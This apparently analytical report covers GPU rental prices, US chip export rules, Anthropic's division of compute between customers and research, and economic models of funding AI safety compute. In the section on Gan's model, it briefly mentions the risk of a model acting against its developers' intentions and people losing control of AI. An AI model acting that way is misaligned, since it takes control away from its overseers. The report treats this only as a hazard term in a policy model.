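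Rents fell more on longer contracts. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on some of the newest chips under multi-year contracts had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to NOWnews今日新聞's *AI算力市場變天？*. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants came to sell and 23 percent to buy. These are individual reports, and most deals in this market are private.

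By early December the indexes looked calmer. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* relays a TechCrunch report that rents had stayed fairly stable, according to the data providers SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Silicon Data. 中财网 describes a small, one-off fall in short-term rents after the regulatory change. On Ornn's index the B200 cost $8.92, up 40 percent from $6.38 three months before. Most of this data comes from neoclouds, and very little covers the largest cloud companies, which dominate demand.

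The rule probably did lower B300 rents outside China. Sellers cited it as their reason for selling, rents rose in China, and the chip whose price fell in the last week of November was the one Asian operators were trying to offload. We don't know how much of the decline the rule caused, because prices had started falling before it and SpaceX was cutting its own. Still, the evidence suggests that foreign and American buyers compete for the same compute. When a data centre operator in Malaysia loses a Chinese customer, it looks for an American one, so renting to Chinese firms abroad had been keeping compute from other buyers.

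None of this evidence gives a price rise per 100,000 exported chips, the measure that the gas studies suggest. "Thousands" of chips for sale is too vague a figure, and many operators could keep serving Chinese customers until February. The end of the 90 days will be a better test, particularly since S&P Global Energy now publishes daily US rental prices for the B300 and three other Nvidia chips. An economist could then compare the B300's price with the prices of chips that Chinese firms rented less.

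### What the prices mean for a safety group

A safety group with $1 million to spend on compute could have bought the following at the prices above.

| Chip and price | GPU-hours for $1 million |
|---|---|
| B300, November 2025, at $4.55 | 220,000 |
| B300, end of October 2026, at $7.72 | 130,000 |
| B300, 24 November 2026, at $7.19 | 139,000 |
| B300, Ornn's late November price of $10.87 | 92,000 |
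| H100, 28 November 2026, at $2.95 | 339,000 |

On Liquid Compute's index, the group lost about 90,000 GPU-hours between November 2025 and the end of October 2026 and regained about 9,500 the following month. Even if the rule caused all of the price decline in November 2026, it reversed only a sixth of the preceding rise. Demand from American laboratories and their customers probably raised rental prices far more than the Chinese firms did, although the rule had been in force for less than a week when Liquid Compute recorded the lower price.

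Many safety experiments don't need a B300. A university group that studies a medium-sized open-weight model can use H100s, which do less work per hour but cost much less. For these chips, the choice of seller can affect the price more than export policy does. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-October an hour of H100 time cost $2.74 in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The university group in the first section of this report, which has $60,000, would get about 21,900 GPU-hours at the transaction price and 17,000 at the advertised price. Some of the price gap may reflect differences in service, but it is several times the size of the November fall in the B300's price.

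Prices also depend on the size of the job. Musk said in late November that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Most academic and non-profit safety work fits easily into the cheaper category, but retraining a very large model to test an alignment method does not, because it requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Musk sells compute and was rebutting reports that his prices were falling, but his claim about small deployments agrees with SemiAnalysis's account of price cuts for small clusters.

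Groups that test models through paid access buy tokens instead of renting GPUs. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) showed that tokens became cheaper during 2026 while GPU rentals became more expensive. By the end of the year, an evaluator who only needs a model's answers could therefore afford more of them, while an interpretability researcher who has to run the model on rented chips could afford less computing time. If chip exports raise rental prices, they do the most harm to safety research that needs access to a model's internals.

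### Rules that put American buyers first

Some members of Congress have proposed to deal with displacement by giving domestic buyers first claim on chips. The best-known proposal, the GAIN AI Act, had the support of Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Before selling advanced chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first, had no backlog of American orders and would not create one by making the sale. Congress left the provision out of the final defence bill that December.

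The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a milder form of the idea in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell China chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The seller must certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from chips for American users. It can ship China at most half as many of any chip as it ships to American customers. Actual exports also depend on how many licences the government grants and whether Chinese firms buy. By 17 November, Mint reported, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

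Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has objected that these sales use up scarce memory. Nvidia said in late 2025, when the government first proposed to allow the sales, that licensed H200 exports to China have no effect on its ability to supply American customers.

The chips' specifications support Moolenaar's argument if memory supply limits chip production. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 has 288, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would equip about 49,000 B300s. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in complete racks, can serve about eight times as many AI agents as an H200. On that estimate, the same memory would serve about four times as many agents in the newer chips. The true advantage may be smaller, because the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput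 when Epoch AI checked its estimate against a real model.

Nvidia's reply is more convincing for chips that already exist than for new production. Nobody can take the memory out of a finished H200 and put it into a B300, and if American customers have moved on to Blackwell, selling old stock to China deprives few of them. But new H200s compete with B300s for the output of the same memory makers. Nvidia could still be right if its suppliers make additional memory for the H200 that nobody would otherwise have ordered. Only Nvidia and those suppliers know whether they do, which is a weakness of a rule that relies on the seller's own certificate.

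Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argue that American firms should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for technology that gives the United States its lead. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that does not exist. The bill would have required exporters to certify that they had no backlog. A company whose customers wait 26 to 40 weeks for a new chip could hardly do so, so the requirement would have worked as a ban on exporting the newest chips while they were scarce. The bill would have done little if chips were plentiful, because American buyers would have declined the chips offered to them and the export would have gone ahead after a delay.

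A priority rule also has longer-term drawbacks. Shutting out some buyers gives memory companies less reason to build new plants, and foreign customers who cannot rely on American suppliers have more reason to buy from Huawei. These drawbacks matter less for sales to China, whose access to the best American chips Washington already restricts, than for sales to a country like Qatar. But the bill would largely not have covered sales to Qatar and other friendly states, and those sales make up much of the trade that the American AI Exports Program promotes.

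A right to buy first is worth most to a company that buys chips in bulk and has somewhere to install them. Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. A university group that spends $60,000 on compute cannot afford a B300 server, which costs about $1 million, so it would benefit only if the cloud companies' extra chips lowered rental prices. Safety teams inside the big laboratories might gain more directly, but only if managers gave them a share of the extra chips.

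Suppose a priority rule keeps 100,000 chips at home, and 1 percent of their time goes to safety research. By the formula in the previous section, safety researchers gain the use of 1,000 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours a year, while exporters lose 100,000 sales. A government could provide the same computing power by allowing the exports on condition that the seller sets aside 1,000 chips for safety researchers. Neither the GAIN AI Act nor the January rule contained a similar provision. Both treated American buyers as a single group, giving a cloud company that runs advertising software the same priority as a laboratory that tests whether models deceive their users.

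## How a laboratory splits its compute between customers and research

American laboratories use some of the chips they buy or rent at home to serve customers abroad, so a chip that Washington keeps in the country can still serve a foreign bank. Whether safety researchers get any time on it depends on how the laboratory divides its compute. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed information about this division in its registration statement, which a company must file before it can sell shares to the public.

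### One pool of chips, bought in advance

The same chip can answer a customer's questions in the afternoon and run a safety experiment in the evening. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic does not disclose how it decides how much compute each workload gets.

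Anthropic uses four kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which are not perfectly interchangeable because engineers have to adapt software to each. A customer's request or a typical safety experiment needs only a few chips, unlike the training of a large model. Customers and safety researchers therefore probably compete with each other for the same machines more directly than either competes with large-model training.

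How much a foreign customer takes from research also depends on the time of day. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips, and American customers use all of them during the working day but only 40 at night, which leaves 60 for research overnight. A customer in Tokyo who uses 30 chips during the American night takes half of the chips left for research. The laboratory doesn't have to buy more chips, so its compute bill doesn't rise. A customer in London, whose afternoon overlaps with the American morning, adds to demand during the busiest hours instead, so the laboratory has to find more chips or make somebody wait.

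Getting more chips takes a long time, so Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The compute it could use in the first half of 2026 therefore depended mostly on forecasts it had made between mid-2024 and mid-2025. When demand exceeds the forecast, Anthropic rents extra compute at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit. This eases the shortage for its own researchers but leaves less compute for other renters, such as university groups.

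Supply responds more to demand over several years, because a laboratory with more customers orders more capacity. The contracts Anthropic names in the filing total roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the chips.

If demand falls short of the forecast, these commitments leave the laboratory with idle chips it has already paid for, and a foreign customer who uses them takes nothing from research. But the laboratory would also be short of money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company that had bought too much computing power could go bankrupt if it grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The laboratory would probably start by ending the leases it can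 get out of. Anthropic's largest such lease, with SpaceX, is worth up to $120.5 billion, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

By contrast, Anthropic was short of compute in at least the first half of 2026, so serving one customer meant withholding compute from someone else. It told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company listed a failure to secure enough computing power among its major risks.

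### Anthropic's compute bill

Tom's Hardware used the filing to work out where the compute went.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

The totals and the cost of serving paying customers are Anthropic's own figures. Tom's Hardware estimated the most that free access could have cost and subtracted it, so the research figure is a minimum. That figure also covers more than research because it includes Anthropic staff using Claude for any of their work, whether that is an AI agent writing code for a new model or an accountant summarising a contract.

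Anthropic's growth in sales did not crowd out research as a whole. Revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, but paying customers' share of the compute fell from 44 percent to 27 percent. Of every extra dollar the company spent on compute, about 71 cents went to training, research and internal use, about 21 cents to paying customers, and the rest to free access.

Part of the reason is that Anthropic made its models more efficient and therefore cheaper to serve. But Anthropic also gave up a lot of immediate income by leaving two thirds of its compute to research and internal use, since each dollar of compute spent on paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue and more customers were waiting. The most likely explanation is that managers set aside most of the research compute first and made customers share the rest. If so, a foreign customer mainly displaces another customer, perhaps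 an American one, and takes little compute from research.

The accounts can't confirm this. They give only six-month totals, which wouldn't show whether a safety team lost its chips for a week when customer demand was high. They also show only that research as a whole did well. Most of that research was probably capability research, which Anthropic needs to have something to sell next year, so safety research could have done much worse than the total suggests.

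### The 6 percent for safety

A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a single week went to safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates that week to 13–20 July. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was about 12 percent, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its*.

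The result depends a good deal on how Anthropic labelled the work. It counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability compute, which makes 6 percent a conservative estimate of the safety share. If a tenth of the research compute served both aims equally, dividing that tenth evenly between them would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 16 percent.

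Westover and Sheffield (2026) also favour strict labels. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, they want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit how much compute goes into making AI more powerful. They would rather label some harmless work as capability research than let a company pass off capability research as something else. That makes sense for a limit that companies might try to evade, but using the same labels to measure how much compute safety research gets produces a figure that is too low.

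One week is also a small sample. The safety share would have looked smaller than usual if a large training run was under way, and larger if the week was quieter. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic itself points out that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research relies more on people's expertise than on chips. A team's share of compute also doesn't measure the quality of its work.

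Outsiders have so far been unable to verify the estimate, but Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor this and its other measurements. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that all the leading companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that auditors check the reports. A series of these reports could show whether the safety share falls in months when foreign sales rise, which data from a single week can't show.

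If the 6 percent share held for all of the $5.93 billion, safety work used about $0.36 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, or about 4 percent of Anthropic's whole compute bill. The estimate is also rough because the sample week came two weeks after the half-year ended, and because the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may not count as research.

The $0.36 billion probably also excludes the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, since running them is part of serving customers. These filters need more compute as traffic grows, so some of the compute used to serve foreign customers goes to a safeguard. Running the filters protects people from misuse of the current model, but researchers don't learn anything from it about how to align the next one.

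### OpenAI and other laboratories

The public figures for OpenAI are less detailed. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises them as $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The payments covered more than serving customers, because they exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue, but the summary doesn't divide them between customers and research. Google's spending would be harder to divide, because the company also rents its chips to others, including Anthropic.

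Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Combined with Anthropic's figures, this gives a rough estimate of how much computing power safety research loses when a chip goes abroad. If all of these laboratories spent 4 percent of their compute on safety, as Anthropic seems to, less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute would go to safety research inside them. The 1 percent assumed in the earlier example of a rule that keeps 100,000 chips at home is therefore about the right size. The share for a particular chip can be much higher or lower, depending on who would have bought it. These laboratories may also account for more than half of all AI compute within a few years, since their compute is growing faster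 than the world's.

### How much foreign customers use

Anthropic does not report how much compute it uses to serve foreign customers, but their share of its revenue allows a rough estimate. The United States accounted for nearly two thirds of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so the rest of the world accounted for just over a third. If foreign customers used 35 percent of the serving compute in the first half of 2026, they used about $0.83 billion worth.

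That calculation treats a customer's share of revenue as its share of compute. This is reasonable for most of Anthropic's business, because about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay roughly in proportion to how much they use a given model. The other $0.8 billion came from subscriptions, where one person may use many times as much compute as another for the same monthly fee.

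A second problem is that the country where Anthropic records a sale is not always the country where the customer uses the model. Amazon and Google, as resellers, made 47 percent of Anthropic's sales that year and collected the payments. An American company may also pay at home for a model that its staff use in India.

Foreigners could have a larger share, judging by usage figures. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Consumers bring Anthropic less revenue than businesses do, and many use the free version, which is not a sale and so not an export. But serving free users still takes compute. If 80 percent of the free access went abroad, that portion used as much as $0.5 billion of compute in the first half of 2026,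 more than safety research got.

### If Anthropic stopped serving them

If Anthropic had sold nothing abroad in those six months and had the $0.83 billion of compute free for other work, the gain to safety research would have depended on who used that compute instead.

If Anthropic had not served foreign customers, the computing power they used would most likely all have gone to waiting American customers, and safety research would have gained nothing. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet and would have wanted to replace the lost income.

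If the compute had gone to research and Anthropic had divided it as before, safety would have received 6 percent, or about $0.05 billion. That would have raised safety's total by 14 percent, from $0.36 billion to $0.41 billion. The other $0.78 billion would have gone to capability research and internal use. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up might consider that a loss, since each extra dollar of safety compute would come with nearly $16 for those other uses.

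If everything had gone to safety research, its compute budget would have more than tripled, to $1.19 billion. Nothing in the filing suggests that Anthropic would have done this.

In the earlier formula, a is the share of the freed compute that goes to safety, and its values in the three outcomes are 0, 0.06 and 1. The next table shows what happens if foreign customers' share of the serving compute is larger than their share of revenue.

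| Foreign share of serving compute | Compute freed | Safety compute if customers at home take it | If research takes it in the usual proportions | If safety takes it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $0.83bn | $0.36bn | $0.41bn | $1.19bn |
| 50% | $1.19bn | $0.36bn | $0.43bn | $1.55bn |
| 80% | $1.90bn | $0.36bn | $0.47bn | $2.26bn |

Even at 80 percent, which is almost certainly too high for paying customers, dividing the freed compute in the usual proportions would give safety research only about a third more compute than it had. Its gain depends far more on who gets the freed compute than on how much is freed.

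A small change in how Anthropic divides its research compute would help safety research as much as ending foreign sales. Raising safety research's share from 6 to 6.8 percent would have given it the same 14 percent increase, and would have reduced the compute for capability research and internal use by less than 1 percent. Raising the share to 20 percent would have given safety research as much as if it had received all the compute freed by ending foreign sales, and would have reduced the compute for the other uses by about 15 percent. In either case, Anthropic would have kept its foreign customers and their revenue, which helps to pay for later compute. That revenue was over $5 billion in those six months if the foreign share of revenue was the same as in 2025.

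*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing capability research by limiting the compute it can use. Its example is a hypothetical laboratory that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 19 percent on customers and 4 percent on other research, which includes safety. After the change, capability research gets 19 percent, customers 51 percent and other research 11 percent. Customers and other research both get almost three times as much as before, so customers and safety researchers compete for compute only as long as the laboratory leaves capability research untouched.

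Foreign sales could still change how a laboratory splits its compute. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. A laboratory that depends on such customers has to keep its models ahead of its rivals', and each new foreign market gives it more income to lose if it falls behind. Managers may respond by moving compute from safety to capability research, even if the foreign customers themselves use very few chips. But American customers can leave just as easily, and they bring in most of the revenue, so the pressure to stay ahead would remain if foreign sales ended.

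A laboratory can protect safety research from both pressures by reserving compute for it, which was one of the options Anthropic discussed in September, according to EconoTimes. The level of protection depends on how the laboratory defines the reserve. If it reserves 6 percent of its research compute for safety research and then moves $1 billion of research compute to a foreign contract, safety research loses $60 million of compute. If it had instead reserved 4 percent of all its compute, which came to the same amount in early 2026, safety research would have lost nothing.

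## Models of who should give up compute for safety

A laboratory that wants more compute for safety research can buy it, take it from its customers or take it from capability research. Exports affect the first two options, because foreign chip orders can make compute more expensive and some of the customers who would lose service are foreign. Two economic models cover these choices, though neither deals directly with exports.

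### When dearer compute makes AI safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every developer suffers a loss.

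Two formulas describe what the compute achieves:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

- A and B are how productive the developer is at each kind of work.
- α and β are how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. At 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result.
- θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. At 0 it gets no harder. At 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety.

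Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 stands for four to one, or 80 percent.

When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Cutting safety compute makes their systems more dangerous, but cutting performance compute makes the systems weaker and easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

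With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer has odds of four to one, and a price rise leads it to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, the odds improve to about 5.7 to one. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to one. Each developer in the model chooses its best split given what the others do, rather than halving both kinds. Jensen and colleagues solved for those choices by computer. The rule held for every combination of values they tested, but they did not prove it mathematically.

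The paper states the condition differently in different sections. According to the abstract, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if performance scales faster than safety. This is only roughly right. If α is 0.4, β is 0.6 and θ is 0.5, performance scales faster, yet a price rise still makes a disaster more likely. The introduction reverses the condition. The formulas and simulations in the body of the paper support θ > α/β.

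Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real AI systems. They expect it to be low, or even negative, for products that people won't buy unless they are safe, such as self-driving cars. Someone who thinks that more capable models will be much harder to control would expect a high θ and conclude from this model that expensive compute is good for safety.

### Foreign orders and foreign rivals

If chip exports raise the price of compute for every developer, they make a disaster less likely when θ is high and more likely when it is low. Developers buy less compute for safety research in both cases, but when θ is high, exports could still reduce the danger because they would also slow capability research.

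This would take time at the largest laboratories, which buy most of their compute in advance. The model leaves out university groups and non-profits, which a price rise would affect sooner. They are not in a race, so more expensive compute would mean fewer experiments for them but would not make anything they build less dangerous. The model also fixes the number of developers, so a price rise cannot drive a small company out of the race and ease the pressure on the others.

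Some exports supply a competitor, which differs from a general price rise. Jensen and colleagues studied the case where one developer gets cheaper compute. If its compute is cheap enough, the others cannot keep up, and the favoured developer can put safety first, but a smaller discount can make a disaster more likely.

The effect of a discount also depends on who gets it. In one set of simulations, one developer was twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and whichever developer got the discount paid half price. When θ was high, a discount for the weaker developer narrowed the gap and gave both a reason to neglect safety. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, it was better to give the weaker one the discount, because it no longer had to neglect safety to keep up.

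Subsidising chips for a foreign developer that trails the American laboratories would resemble the discount for the weaker competitor, but most sales under the American AI Exports Program probably would not. A ministry that buys AI agents for its records office is not trying to build the most capable model, so its order affects the race only through the price and supply of compute.

### A regulator divides one laboratory's compute

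In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers decide how much to spend on safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) instead considers what a regulator should require of a single laboratory. The model covers the period between AI that can do all of a company's software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. The laboratory initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

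The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan gives the risk of this as:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S)

- λ is the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet.
- F is the capability of the laboratory's best model, which rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.
- Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, per month.
- h(F) is the monthly risk from having a model of capability F in use, since it has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions or to be misused.
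- k(F) is the risk from each unit of capability gained, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the risk that remains. With no safety knowledge it is 1, and when S reaches 0.69 it is one half.

Slowing down does not always reduce the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk from using the model, h(F), is 2 percent a month and that progress at full speed adds another 2 percent a month. A month of progress at full speed then carries a total risk of 4 percent. The same progress at half speed takes two months, each with a risk of 2 percent from using the model and 1 percent from progress, for a total of 6 percent. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the laboratory learns enough in the extra time to cut that 6 percent by more than a third.

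In Gan's baseline, the laboratory learns enough about safety for a slower pace to reduce the risk. At the starting shares, safety knowledge grows fast enough to cut the hazard by about 8 percent a month, and an early delay gives that knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, a slower pace would increase the risk.

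More compute speeds up this learning, but less than proportionally. At the starting share of 5 percent, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory gets it from activities such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share to 10 percent therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets H so that this probability is 75 percent at full speed.

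The regulator tries to minimize H within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the laboratory. Customers may lose no more than a set amount of the service they would have received during the period, 11.5 percent in the main case. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it. When customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they therefore lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the service's value. The compute they give up raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent.

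### Why the threshold is 63.5 percent

If a laboratory takes compute for safety research from its customers, they lose service immediately, but the pace of progress doesn't change. Customers keep their compute if the laboratory takes it from capability research instead, but they wait longer for better models. The laboratory also takes longer to reach the point where it no longer needs capability research and can use that compute for other things.

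How much customers lose from this delay depends on how much of the freed compute they can use. If they can use all of it, their share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent when the period ends, so they lose a great deal with each month of delay. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, or there is not enough demand, their share rises no higher than the original 45 percent and they lose little by waiting.

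Gan compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, when safety already has 14.8 percent of the compute. Moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end by about three days and reduces the hazard 25 percent more than moving a point from customers. But if customers are about to get 95 percent of the compute, they lose so much service from the delay that taking compute from research removes only 0.062 of hazard per unit of lost service, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If customers are about to get 45 percent, taking compute from research removes 0.111.

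Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for the extra safety research if customers' share after the period is 63.5 percent. If the share is higher, the compute should come from customers, because slowing progress would keep them from a large increase in service. If it is lower, the compute should come from capability research.

| Who funds the extra safety research | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
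|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting shares) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers, constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers, in two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers, in twelve stages | 50% | over a third at first, 5% from halfway | the rest | 51.0% |
| Capability research, constant share, if customers cannot use the freed compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

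Using compute for safety early lowers the risk further for the same total loss to customers. Safety knowledge gained in the first month reduces the hazard in every later month. Customers also lose less when the laboratory diverts compute early, because it has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

### When capability research should pay

The answer changes if the laboratory starts with more of its compute in capability research. One percentage point is then a smaller part of the research budget, so giving it up causes less delay. Once capability research holds more than 64 percent of the compute, it is the better source of safety compute even if customers could use everything it frees. (This figure is unrelated to the 63.5 percent threshold, which is the customers' share after the period ends.)

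Gan applies this to Anthropic and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. But that share also includes free access, safety research and staff use unrelated to research. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's highest estimate for free access, and then counting 6 percent of the remainder as safety research, leaves 62 percent. If free access cost almost nothing, the figure is 69 percent. Both figures still include the unrelated staff use, so Anthropic could be on either side of the 64 percent line, as Gan acknowledges. Gan also cites estimates for OpenAI that fall on both sides of the line, with research and development taking about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

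Evidence on what customers will pay strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research. Gan assumes that the value customers get from compute rises with its square root, so each additional unit is worth moderately less to them. If the value rises with the fourth root instead, customers lose more from giving up compute and gain less from the later increase. The share of compute that customers must hold before it is better to take it from them then rises to 240 percent. Since their share can't exceed 100 percent, capability research should give up the compute in every case. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for AI tokens that imply an even faster decline in value. Demand may respond more strongly to price over several years, which would favour taking compute from customers.

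The service limit also matters because customers value their remaining compute more as they give up more of it. If the regulator lets them lose more than about 30 percent of their service, capability research becomes the better source of further safety compute, even in the baseline.

### How much the risk figures depend on assumptions

Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gave the numbers only as an illustration and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. In its example, good regulation lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and works out from this how productive safety research must be.

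If safety research were a quarter as productive, with the same underlying dangers, the risk at full speed would be 97.9 percent. Raising safety's share to 14.5 percent would lower it only to 96.8 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continued at full strength, the risk would be over 99 percent even with the extra safety research.

The threshold for choosing between customers and capability research stays at 63.5 percent whether the starting risk is 5 percent or 90 percent, because a lower starting risk reduces the benefit of both options equally. If the starting risk is 25 percent, customer-funded safety research lowers it to about 16 percent with a constant share and 14 percent with early spending.

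Gan's paper is a preprint. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and Gan reports checking its output.

### Foreign customers in Gan's model

Gan's model treats all customers alike, wherever they live. If foreigners used 35 percent of the compute for customers, as a rough estimate from Anthropic's revenue suggests, they would account for nearly 16 of the 45 percentage points that go to customers. The constant customer-funded rule requires fewer than 10 points, so the laboratory could take all of it from foreign customers. A government that ignored foreign customers' losses would see no loss in this, but Gan's model counts the same loss as if the compute came from domestic customers.

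In the model, an export restriction can raise or lower the risk, depending on who gets the compute it frees. When safety has 14.8 percent of the compute, moving one percentage point from customers to safety lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.033, while moving it to capability research raises the hazard by about 0.008. The hazard falls only if at least a fifth of the freed compute goes to safety.

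At the starting shares, safety research benefits more from each additional percentage point of compute. Under Gan's formulas, a laboratory that stopped serving foreign customers would need to give safety about 9 percent of the freed compute to keep the risk of catastrophe from rising. If it gave only 6 percent, Anthropic's estimated share, a catastrophe would become slightly more likely. The margin is small, though, and Anthropic's share could be above 9 percent with less strict labels for what counts as safety research.

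The model also leaves out revenue. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving compute in the first half of 2026. At that rate, moving 22 percent of that compute to safety research would have cost it roughly $3.6 billion in sales. The loss might be much smaller if it raised its prices. The demand estimates that Gan cites suggest that a 1 percent price rise reduces token use by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run, so revenue would hardly change. But if only one laboratory raised its prices, its customers could go to a competitor.

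Gan assumes that total compute grows at the same rate regardless of sales. This is reasonable over a year or two, but a laboratory that loses foreign customers will probably order fewer chips later, and its safety team could end up with a larger share of a smaller total.

Chip exports fit the model even less well. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge depends on the percentage of compute that goes to safety research, not on the number of chips. A laboratory that lost half its chips to foreign buyers but divided the rest in the same proportions would learn as much about safety each month as before, while its capability research slowed. Since slower progress reduces the risk in the baseline, the exports would appear to make AI safer.

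That conclusion follows from how Gan defined safety learning, so it is not evidence that safety researchers can manage with fewer chips. Gan also tests versions in which safety research benefits from the absolute amount of compute, so losing chips would slow it down. Those versions better fit research that involves retraining large models, which takes a certain number of chips regardless of their share of the total.

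### Pledged and proposed shares

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for safety in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this work, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

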